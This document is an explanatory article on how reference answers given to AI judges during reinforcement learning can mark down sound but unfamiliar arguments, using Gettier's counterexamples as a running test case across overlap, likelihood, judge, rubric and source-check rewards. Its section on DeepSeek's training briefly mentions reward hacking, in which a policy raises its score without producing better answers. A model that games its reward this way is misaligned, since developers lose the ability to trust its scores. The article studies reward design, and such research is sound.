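# Reference answers in AI judging and the penalty on novel arguments

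## Judge rewards, reference answers and standard positions

Developers train large language models partly by having them answer questions and rewarding the better answers. Code can score a sum or a computer program but not a philosophy essay, so developers use a second language model, the judge, to score essays. They often also give the judge a reference answer to the same question for comparison, written by an expert or another model, or taken from a canonical source such as a textbook or encyclopedia. The reference helps the judge catch mistakes, but it may also lead the judge to mark down a sound argument merely for departing from it. Training on such marks would push a model toward standard positions, the views and arguments already found in the usual sources on a question. Few studies have measured this effect directly in philosophical writing, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics,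 factual questions and research ideas.

### How a score trains a model

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers to each question. At each training step, the software draws a new question, samples several answers from the policy, obtains a score for each, and adjusts the policy to make the better-scoring answers more probable. A score that comes from a judge is called a judge reward.

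DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a version that many later projects use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The company sampled 16 answers to each question and took 32 questions at a time, so 512 scored answers went into every step. GRPO converts each score into an "advantage" by comparing it with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

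Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It also caps the size of each change and adds a penalty if the model drifts far from an earlier copy of itself.

An answer's score relative to its group matters more than its absolute score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of eight answers to one question, in which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The formula gives the six an advantage of about +0.5, the answer at 0.6 about −0.3, and the answer at 0 about −2.6. Although 0.6 out of 1 looks respectable, training makes that answer less likely because it scored below the group's average. If all eight had received the same score, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

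DeepSeek-AI scored mathematics and code answers by rule, matching a final answer or running a program against test cases. It avoided learned reward models for those tasks because they are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that raise the score without being better. For general requests, which rules could not score, it used learned reward models but limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that training on them for longer may lead to hacking.

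### Questions without a checkable answer

Open-ended tasks rarely have a single correct answer, as *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out, and the quality of an explanation depends on factuality, completeness and organisation, among other things. Developers therefore usually have a judge grade answers against written criteria. The judge may also describe an answer's strengths and faults, but standard reinforcement learning uses only the final score. Having no good signal is worse. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models optimised for open-ended writing without a verifier tend to produce fluent text of low quality.

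Philosophy is an extreme case of a field whose answers are hard to check. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith compares it with other fields that depend on argument. A forecast about the distant future is hard to check today, but one can grade older or shorter-range forecasts and learn something about the method. Philosophy, and ethics above all, has no such workaround. One can observe how opinion shifts and converges, but the consensus may still be wrong, and Carlsmith thinks it feels much less like "ground truth" than an observed outcome does. A reference answer in philosophy usually records a consensus or one author's position, not a fact as in arithmetic, so a judge that treats it as the truth is grading answers on whether they agree with that view.

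Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here in his own name, cares about this for a practical reason. Much philosophy consists of extending concepts to cases their users never considered, and advanced AI systems will have to do this constantly. His main example is manipulation. A system far better than any parent or advertiser at predicting how people respond will meet many situations in which ordinary practice does not settle what counts as manipulation. Some of those situations may be too complicated to explain to a human. In others, the way the system put the question would determine the answer. Such systems would need both the capability and the disposition to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith expects the capability to arrive eventually and regards the disposition as the harder part. He acknowledges that most catastrophic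 misbehaviour can be recognised without subtle philosophy, and that people get many philosophical questions wrong without lasting harm. Still, if judge rewards train a model mainly to restate accepted analyses, the model will be badly prepared for cases that no accepted analysis covers.

A second motive is AI safety research. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the work of reducing AI risks cannot practically be tested empirically and must rely on argument, and that a great deal may depend on how soon models can do this work as well as human experts. Models tend to be weaker at tasks where nobody can verify the result. To measure the skill, the team assembled 560 texts that each defend a position, collected 1,461 arguments against them, and had researchers rate the arguments, which did not require knowing which conclusions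 were true. On the full index, which combines this dataset with two smaller tests, the best model in August 2026 was Claude Opus 5, with 73.6 points against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Current models are therefore useful but fallible judges of conceptual argument, and designers have good reason to help them.

### Why designers give judges a reference

The practice of giving judges a reference answer goes back to the first systematic study of language models as judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper described judges that compare two answers, judges that grade a single answer, and reference-guided grading, which adds a reference solution to either. The researchers introduced the reference because GPT-4, then the strongest judge, had accepted incorrect answers to elementary mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials.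 GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked them separately, but seeing the wrong answer misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6 of 20, but it often copied the candidate's mistake into its own working. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing the candidate's answer and put its solution in the grading prompt as the reference, which cut the failures to 3 of 20.

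The experiment was small, with twenty trials on ten questions and a 2023 model, but it helps explain how a reference answer aids a judge. Although GPT-4 could produce everything in the reference unaided, the reference gave the judge a fixed answer to compare with a plausible wrong one. Unlike philosophical questions, these problems had one right result, so an answer that disagreed with a correct reference was wrong.

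Designers also use references to supply knowledge that the judge may lack, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as their main use in factual tasks. References also spread the scores out. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research reports and had the judge score each report side by side with a reference report, because that allows finer distinctions than scoring the report alone. A final score above 0.5 means the report beat the reference. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model turn a reference into a rubric (a weighted list of grading criteria), using a prompt which warns that the reference is "an ideal response but not necessarily exhaustive". So designers know that good answers can differ from the reference, but whether the judge allows for this depends on how the design turns the reference into a score.

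In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model several times on the same questions and changed only the reward. Training with a judge that scored similarity to a reference answer gave the best result on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, with 50.1 against 44.4 for a judge with no reference and no rubric. It gave a much lower score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about format and length (10.5 against 34.2), and a slightly lower one on a benchmark of general writing (37.1 against 38.8). Medical answers need particular facts and warnings, and a good reference contains most of them, so similarity to it is a fair proxy for quality. None of the seven benchmarks tests philosophical argument.

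### The example: Gettier against justified true belief

Suppose the question is "What is knowledge?" and the reference answer is that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Philosophers dispute how standard this view ever was. McGinn, in *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?*, calls it the accepted theory of its day, while Dutant (2015), in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, denies that it was the traditional one. The answer to be graded is Gettier's argument in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), a paper of about three pages.

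Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumes that if a person is justified in believing P, sees that P entails Q, and accepts Q for that reason, they are justified in believing Q.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of it. His conclusion is true, and he believes it on good evidence. But he does not know it, because he inferred it from the coins in Jones's pocket, and the coins in his own pocket make it true.

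In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or his friend Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Again Smith has a justified true belief without knowledge, so the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. Gettier leaves open whether they are necessary.

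Gettier's argument is among the most widely accepted in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) reports nearly universal agreement among contemporary epistemologists that such counterexamples exist, though McGinn still defends the old analysis. The example is useful here because a low mark for Gettier's answer is clearly an error. A judge asked to check agreement with the reference could easily make that error, because the candidate answer denies the claim that the reference makes.

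The example is artificial in one respect, because standard surveys of the subject now include Gettier's cases. A present-day judge's training data therefore contains them many times, and the judge might use that knowledge to overrule the reference. The example stands for an argument that the usual sources do not yet contain. Such an argument can still have precedents, as Gettier's did. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a traveller who mistakes a mirage for water and then happens to find real water under a rock at the same spot, and Bertrand Russell described someone who checks a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the right time.

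### False negatives and false positives

A judge gives a false negative when it marks a sound answer wrong or too low, as when it fails Gettier's argument for contradicting the reference answer. It gives a false positive when it marks an unsound answer right or too high, as when it rewards an essay that repeats the words "justified true belief" and supports them with a circular argument.

Both errors occur even when the judge is given the reference answer. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of each from medical questions. One answer, about a benign muscle tumour, omitted secondary details such as the tumour's common locations and received 0, although the researchers considered it correct enough. Another listed three possible conditions where the reference had four. The researchers judged that only one matched the reference,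 but the answer received the full mark of 1.

Reducing a judge's false negatives often increases its false positives, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues found that judges became more lenient when they gave the verdict before the written critique instead of after it. The judges correctly marked more of the satisfied criteria as satisfied, but they also wrongly marked more of the unsatisfied criteria as satisfied. The study took its correct labels from a majority vote of three stronger models, so a judge's mistake would not be counted as an error if those models shared it.

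### The novelty penalty

The novelty penalty is the average score that a sound unfamiliar argument loses against an equally good familiar one. For arguments to which experts give the same quality rating q:

penalty at q = E[score | sound, familiar, quality q] − E[score | sound, unfamiliar, quality q]

E is the expected (average) score. Averaging over the levels of quality gives a single figure for a judge. The definition uses a difference because a uniformly harsh judge does little damage in training. If the judge takes 0.2 off every answer's score, the group mean also falls by 0.2 and every advantage stays the same. Subtracting the group mean does not remove a deduction that applies only to unfamiliar arguments.

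Measuring the novelty penalty requires comparing familiar and unfamiliar answers of equal quality, since most unfamiliar arguments may well be bad. In an invented example, 60% of familiar answers to a question are sound, but only 10% of unfamiliar ones are. An unbiased judge gives 0.9 to sound answers and 0.2 to unsound ones, so familiar answers average 0.62 and unfamiliar ones 0.27. The gap is 0.35, even though the novelty penalty is zero. If a second judge gives sound unfamiliar answers only 0.6 and scores the rest the same way, the penalty for those answers is 0.3, but the gap between the averages grows only to 0.38. A low average for novel answers is therefore not evidence of a penalty, and even a large penalty may barely change that average.

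The measurement therefore needs expert ratings, which are slow to collect and imperfect. For a validation set of about 50 arguments, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate each argument and then spent seven to eight hours discussing the results. One researcher rated nearly all of the full dataset. The team estimates that, because human ratings are noisy, even a model with the best possible judgement would score only about 85 out of 100 on it. This noise makes a measured penalty less precise. A bias shared by the experts is harder to deal with. If they also underrate unfamiliar arguments, the matching builds their bias into the comparison, and the measured penalty is smaller than the real one.

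## How a reference answer enters the score

A reference answer can affect a score even when no judge reads it. Some rewards count the words that an answer shares with the reference, and others measure the probability the policy assigns to the reference text after reasoning about the question. A judge may compare the answer with the reference directly or apply a rubric that a model wrote from the reference. In another design, software checks each claim in the answer against a source such as Wikipedia.

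All five reward similarity to some text, which is reasonable as long as more similar answers tend to be better. Reference anchoring is the tendency to reward similarity more than its link to quality justifies. The formulas and prompts differ in how strongly they build in this tendency, and scoring Gettier's answer against the reference "Knowledge is justified true belief" shows the differences.

### Word overlap and embedding similarity

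The oldest automatic way to compare two texts is to count the words they share. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, takes an answer and one or more references and ignores the question. With the usual equal weights, its formula is:

BLEU = BP × exp[¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)]

Here p₁ is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the answer. ROUGE-L, a related metric, is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. BERTScore compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each word in context, so synonyms can also earn credit.

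Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU, which researchers had long thought inadequate for open-ended writing, can agree with users' preferences nearly as often as a trained reward model. They took 889 pairs of chatbot answers for which users had recorded a preference. With five references written by language models, BLEU favoured the same answer as the user 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. BLEU's agreement with users depended heavily on the quality of the reference. A single reference from a leading model of the time, such as GPT-4o, gave more than 72% agreement, while one from a very small model gave 60.9%, which was worse than picking by length.

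The team then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, on 5,000 mostly writing-related prompts. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average on four instruction-following benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with the reward model raised it to 45.9, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the references, raised it to 40.0. On creative tasks the BLEU-trained model scored 66.7 and the one trained with the reward model scored 67.2, so matching a single reference did no visible harm there. These scores are weak evidence of originality, though, since a conventional story can score well. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can have few words in common. Sound arguments worded differently from the reference present the same difficulty.

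Overlap rewards are still in use. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) applies one to tasks without a checkable answer, including poetry:

similarity = 0.6 × F1 + 0.4 × ROUGE-L

F1 combines the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. It doesn't measure whether the answer agrees with the reference. The bare denial "Justified true belief is not knowledge" contains all five words of the reference and one other, which gives an F1 of 0.91, a ROUGE-L of 0.55 and a similarity of 0.76. "To know something is to believe it truly and with good reason" expresses the reference's view but has an F1 of only 0.12, because the only word they share is "is". Gettier's full answer would also score low, because the reference doesn't mention coins, Fords or Barcelona. Embeddings would raise the paraphrase's score but add little credit for the coins,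 since nothing in the reference corresponds to them.

### The probability of the reference text

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the policy itself can supply the score. In VeriFree, the method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the policy first writes its reasoning z about a question x. The software then puts the reference answer y* in the place of the policy's own answer and computes how probable the policy finds it:

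reward = π(y* | x, z)

The reward is π(y* | x, z), the probability that the policy π writes the reference answer y* given x and the reasoning z. If only one string of words is correct, this equals the average result of an exact-match check, which gives 1 when the policy writes y* and 0 otherwise. Computing the average directly removes the noise from sampling an answer. Each update makes reasoning more likely if it raised the probability of the reference. It also trains the policy to write the reference itself, more strongly when the reward is high.

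The equality fails when several answers are correct. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens (words or pieces of words), where this problem is small. When they added equivalent correct answers to a mathematics dataset, results improved slightly. Their largest VeriFree model scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, compared with 65.9% when a second model checked each answer against the reference. Across three model sizes and two tests, VeriFree had the higher overall average in five of six comparisons but the lower philosophy score in five of six, by 1.4 to 4.3 points. The differences are small and may be noise, and multiple-choice questions leave no room for a novel argument anyway.

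Longer references need a different formula. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 200-token reference with a probability of 0.8 at every token has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, averaged the token probabilities instead. They give the example of a three-token reference with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtracted the average that the reference gets without any reasoning, so that easy references earn nothing extra, and kept the result between 0 and 1:

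reward = clip(mean probability of y* after z − mean probability of y* without z)

Other versions score the reference answer's probability differently. *NOVER* (2025), whose tasks include story writing, uses perplexity, which falls as a text becomes more probable, and rewards each attempt by its rank within the group. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the logarithm of the probability, which gives a finer signal than a right-or-wrong verdict. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers many such methods, including Direct Reasoning Optimization, which gives more weight to the reference tokens whose probability varies most across attempts.

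As Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) note in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, these rewards all depend on the reasoning and the reference, but not on the answer that the policy would have given. This is especially bad for Gettier's argument. Suppose the policy's reasoning works through the ten coins and concludes that the three conditions are insufficient. The software discards that conclusion, inserts "Knowledge is justified true belief" and measures how probable this sentence is as a continuation. The more clearly the reasoning refutes the reference, the less probable the reference becomes. Under the RLPR formula, such reasoning would probably earn 0, the same as useless reasoning.

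Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested long answers. They trained two models of 3 billion parameters on about 50,000 written proofs and, separately, on about 50,000 general instructions with mostly long answers. On the proofs, the models learned essentially nothing from the plain probability reward, because the probabilities were too small. The log-probability reward worked only as well as supervised fine-tuning on the references, and the reasoning almost disappeared. On proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9. Measures that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. The researchers mention an earlier group that beat supervised fine-tuning with a related reward after training roughly ten times longer. These long-answer experiments measured success by the probability the models assigned to unseen references, so we can't tell from them whether the models wrote good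 proofs. The results do suggest that, for essay-length answers and with an ordinary training budget, using the log-probability reward amounts to imitating the reference.

### A judge that compares the answer with the reference

Unlike a formula, a judge can decide that an answer is right even if it differs from the reference. The prompt affects how free the judge is to do so. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, compared prompts on 1,385 items from five datasets. Each item had an instruction, two answers and a human verdict on which was better. GPT-4o wrote the references, 11 weaker open models served as judges, and every judge saw each pair in both orders.

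In the RefMatch prompt, the judge's only task is to pick the answer with "closer similarity to the reference", though it should ignore shared words if an answer fails to follow the instruction. In the RefEval prompt, the judge picks the answer that follows the instruction better. The prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and the judge is supposed to check facts against it and consider how closely each answer matches it. The judge is also supposed to discourage extraneous content that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output".

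The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the human ones. The last column comes from a separate run in which GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself.

| Prompt | Average of 11 judges | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no reference | 72.3 | 86.9 |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt, no reference | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| Earlier prompt with a reference, little guidance | 74.0 | 86.3 |
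| RefMatch | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| RefEval | 79.1 | 87.6 |

RefEval beat the plain prompt by 6.8 points, and the team's own reference-free prompt accounts for 1.4 of them. Adding a reference without much guidance on how to use it helped little, so the instructions matter. The weakest judges gained most. Mistral 7B rose from 47.0% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%.

The GPT-4o column is more relevant to the novelty penalty. GPT-4o is as capable as the model that wrote the references. It gained almost nothing from RefEval, and lost 2.3 points when its task was to match the reference. This is a modest difference in one judge, but it is what reference anchoring would produce if GPT-4o favoured likeness to the reference over its own better judgement. Better references may still help strong judges. On a set of deliberately misleading answers, GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval rose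 from 86.8% to 88.4% after an expert improved some of the references. But the expert revised only 23 references, all from items that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the edits could correct this judge's errors but were unlikely to cause new ones.

References also raised agreement among the 11 judges from 76.6% to 81.4% of cases. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the judges sharing a standard. Agreement would also rise if all the judges leaned toward the same text, so it is weak evidence of accuracy.

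Suppose the two answers are Gettier's argument and a competent essay restating the reference. RefMatch clearly favours the essay. Under RefEval, the judge has three reasons to favour it too: Gettier's answer contradicts a reference that the prompt describes as factually correct, resembles that reference less than the essay does, and goes beyond it with the examples of the coins and the Ford. The judge may still recognise that Gettier's argument is sound, since its main task is to decide which answer follows the instruction better, but to prefer that argument it would have to go against much of its prompt.

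Shi and colleagues also used their judges for training. They first fine-tuned two models on answers that DeepSeek-V3 had written to 60,000 instructions. Each model then wrote five new answers to every instruction and judged them in pairs, with the DeepSeek-V3 answer as the reference. The team trained each model on the best and worst of the five using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. They repeated the DPO stage with other scoring methods, including ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are benchmarks on which another model judges the answers against GPT-4's.

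| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO with reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO with RefEval judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
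| Then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Using a reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points over the reference-free judge and brought a model judging itself to about the level of ArmoRM. Judges also did much better than overlap metrics that used the same references. The gains were substantial in coding and mathematics, but the Qwen model gained less on creative tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest that references are harder to use well when a task is open-ended.

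These results don't measure novel arguments separately. The test sets cover instruction following, with tasks such as classifying, extracting, rewriting and summarising. The team left out one dataset's brainstorming and open question-answering items, partly because human verdicts on them are more subjective. If sound but novel arguments are rare in the data, a judge could mark down every one and still produce these figures.

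A reference can also come with its own score. Many prompts for grading on a scale from 1 to 5 label the reference as a 5. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write references that deserved only 1, 2, 3 or 4, and showed them with those labels to five judges. The grades changed even though the answers being graded stayed the same. DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give scores close to the reference's score. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the correlation with the trusted scores shifted by as much as 0.2. Because the text and the label changed together, the experiment can't show how much each affected the grades.

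References worth 5 gave the best agreement with human graders. DeepSeek-V3 gave the top mark to more than half of the answers when it had no reference, and to fewer when it saw one worth 5. A perfect example therefore seems to correct leniency on ordinary answers. It is less suitable for an answer like Gettier's, which is better than the reference, because the judge already has the reference as its example of a 5.

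### A rubric written from the reference

A rubric puts a step between the reference and the judge, which checks the answer against the criteria. In the simplest version, the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

The prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* sorts criteria into four groups. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, whose omission "invalidates the response". Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness, optional ones cover style and extra depth, and pitfalls cover common mistakes. If the question requires a clear conclusion, the model writing the criteria has to make that conclusion an essential criterion. In philosophy, this can make the standard position a condition for passing.

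For the question about knowledge, a model might write these criteria (the weights and wording are invented):

- Essential, 5 points: concludes that knowledge is justified true belief.
- Important, 3 points: names all three conditions.
- Important, 3 points: explains why a lucky guess is not knowledge.
- Optional, 1 point: gives an example.

Gettier names the conditions and gives examples, so he gets 4 points out of 12, or 0.33. An essay that asserts the reference's conclusion and supports it badly could get all 12. If the essential criterion were "takes a clear position on whether the three conditions suffice, and supports it", Gettier would get 9 points, or 0.75. The reference is the same in both cases, so the score depends heavily on whether the model that writes the rubric makes the reference's conclusion a criterion or accepts any clear, supported position on the same question.

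Neither version awards the counterexample any points beyond the one for giving an example. This kind of rubric does not deduct points for material that the reference lacks, though a judge following RefEval might. An answer with a novel argument loses the points attached to the standard argument, but no others unless the novel argument matches a pitfall.

Rubrics can also reward reasoning more directly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematical rubrics that penalise spurious steps even when the final answer is correct. Similar criteria for an essay could cover whether each premise is plausible and whether the conclusion follows, and they would apply to Gettier as well as to his opponents. A model is less likely to write such criteria if it works mainly from a reference answer that states a conclusion.

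In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model synthesises a reference answer from its own attempts at a question, and a fixed copy of the model turns the reference into yes-or-no criteria. The criteria are meant partly to reward content over style. But for a philosophical question, the synthesis is likely to contain whatever most of the attempts said. If one attempt in sixteen found a Gettier case and the synthesis left it out, no criterion would cover it.

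### Support in a canonical source

Factuality metrics use a whole body of text in place of a single reference answer. FActScore, a metric from 2023, splits an answer into short factual claims and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is a proportion:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

Used alone as a reward, this would favour very short answers, since a single supported claim earns the full mark. VeriScore, a later metric for long answers, therefore adds a recall term. Chang and colleagues used it to check their BLEU-trained model, with recall measured against K, the median number of claims for the dataset:

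recall = min(supported claims ÷ K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On two of three question sets, the BLEU-trained model scored higher on VeriScore than models trained with a reward model or by supervised fine-tuning. On the third, it scored about the same as the reward-model version. So for factual questions, answers that are more like a good reference also seem to be better supported by outside sources. Chang and colleagues add that VeriScore evaluates individual claims, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the response answers the question.

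That limitation is serious for arguments, because a source check does not test whether one claim follows from another. Suppose the source is an encyclopedia from before 1963 and Gettier's answer contains ten claims. The encyclopedia supports six background claims, such as the three conditions. It does not support the other four, which include the verdict that Smith lacks knowledge and the conclusion that the conditions are insufficient. With K = 10, precision, recall and F1@K are all 0.6, while an essay with ten supported claims and an invalid inference scores 1. The statements about Smith's coins are a further problem, because no encyclopedia describes Smith. The software would either count them as unsupported or exclude them as fiction, which would leave the argument out of the score.

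An encyclopedia article often reports several positions and the objections to each, so a source can support a minority view that a single reference answer would leave out. Most of Gettier's answer would pass a check against a present-day encyclopedia. Checking against a source also guards against invented facts and quotations, which philosophical essays can contain too. But it cannot credit a conclusion that an answer establishes for the first time.

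### How much room each route leaves

No experiment has compared these designs on sound arguments that the reference lacks, so any ranking has to rest on the formulas and prompts.

1. **A rubric** can leave the most room, because its criteria can concern the quality of the reasoning and material outside the reference need not lose points.
2. **A judge that sees the reference** comes next. It reads the whole answer and may recognise a sound argument. RefEval leaves it some freedom to do so, and RefMatch very little.
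3. **A check against a source** gives credit for the familiar premises of a new argument, and counts its new claims as failures.
4. **Word overlap** gives credit only for shared wording, so every novel passage dilutes the score, although disagreement as such costs nothing.
5. **The probability of the reference** leaves the least room, since reasoning earns less the more it counts against the reference.

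The top two places in the ranking are the least certain. If a rubric's essential criterion is the reference's conclusion, a judge that applies it literally has to fail Gettier even if it finds his argument convincing. Gettier could therefore score lower under such a rubric than with a capable judge using RefEval.

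## The judge's own beliefs as a second reference

A judge can favour standard positions even when its prompt contains no reference answer. It has learned from its training texts what people usually write about a question, and it can compare an essay with that. For example, a model trained only on books from before 1963 would know definitions of knowledge like justified true belief, but not Gettier's counterexamples to them.

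The evidence on how much such knowledge affects grading comes from factual questions, chatbot answers and short stories, not from philosophical essays.

### Swapping the reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what judges do when the reference contradicts what they have learned. They took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. For each question they replaced the correct reference with a false one. Thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families then graded two answers, one true and one that agreed with the false reference.

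One question was who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup. The correct reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaced him with another person from the same dataset, such as Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A plausible swap replaced him with a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept only false references that every judge considered wrong.

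The judge was prompted to grade against the reference, so the right verdict depended only on whether the answer agreed with it. Accuracy is the share of right verdicts across both answers, and a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The table gives the drop in percentage points on all four sets.

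| Question set | GPT-4o, random swap | GPT-4o, plausible swap | GPT-5, random swap | GPT-5, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 37.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| SciQ | 48.7 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| PopQA | 27.1 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| FreshQA | 32.8 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Larger models were not reliably better. On SciQ with random swaps, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Training a model to reason before it answers may help. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. But the reasoning version of the smaller Qwen3 4B fell to 58.3%.

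Changing the prompt did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. Telling it to ignore outside knowledge reduced its drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. In one case, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the judge rejected a matching answer because the enemy is Shere Khan.

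Three further comparisons support the view that stored knowledge causes these failures. Accuracy dropped more when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. It dropped less on questions about fast-changing facts, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. The drop nearly vanished when the new reference matched the judge's own belief, meaning the answer it gave when asked directly.

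The last comparison is harder to interpret than it looks. It could use only questions on which the judge's answer differed from the dataset's. For GPT-4o, this left 327 of the NQ-Open questions. On many of these, the judge may have been unsure, or both answers may have been acceptable. For example, the dataset's answer for a word meaning the separation of church and state was "separationism", while GPT-4o's was "secularism". A judge with no firm view could easily follow either reference.

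### Which answers the judges rejected

Judges with similar accuracy made quite different mistakes. The next table covers random swaps on SciQ, where the reference was always false. A judge that followed the reference perfectly would score 100% in both columns.

| Judge | Rejected the true answer | Accepted the false answer that matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 30.3% |
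| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds, so in effect an answer had to agree with both the reference and what GPT-4o had learned. Qwen2.5 72B usually accepted the true answer despite the reference, and the small reasoning model mostly accepted either. GPT-5 followed the prompt and therefore rejected a true answer 91.8% of the time.

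A present-day judge was trained on text about Gettier's cases, so if the reference is "Knowledge is justified true belief", his answer is like the true answer in this experiment. A judge that behaved like Qwen2.5 72B would probably accept it, while one that behaved like GPT-5 would probably reject it, at least under a prompt that defines correctness as agreement with the reference. GPT-5 was the strongest judge in the study, so designers can't assume that a better judge will overrule a bad reference. They would have to tell it when it may do so.

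An argument that nobody has published is in a worse position, because it may conflict with both the reference and the judge's own knowledge. The closest condition in the experiment is a false answer graded against the original, correct reference. GPT-5 rejected at least 95% of those answers on every question set, and it was right to, because Lee and colleagues had deliberately made them false. The study therefore measures how closely a judge follows a reference, not how fairly it treats sound new arguments. It also used short factual answers, such as "Joyce John II won the award", which give a judge no reason to revise its view. Gettier, by contrast, offers cases that a reader can check by thinking about them. Such an argument might lead a judge to a conclusion it would not have reached alone, but this experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

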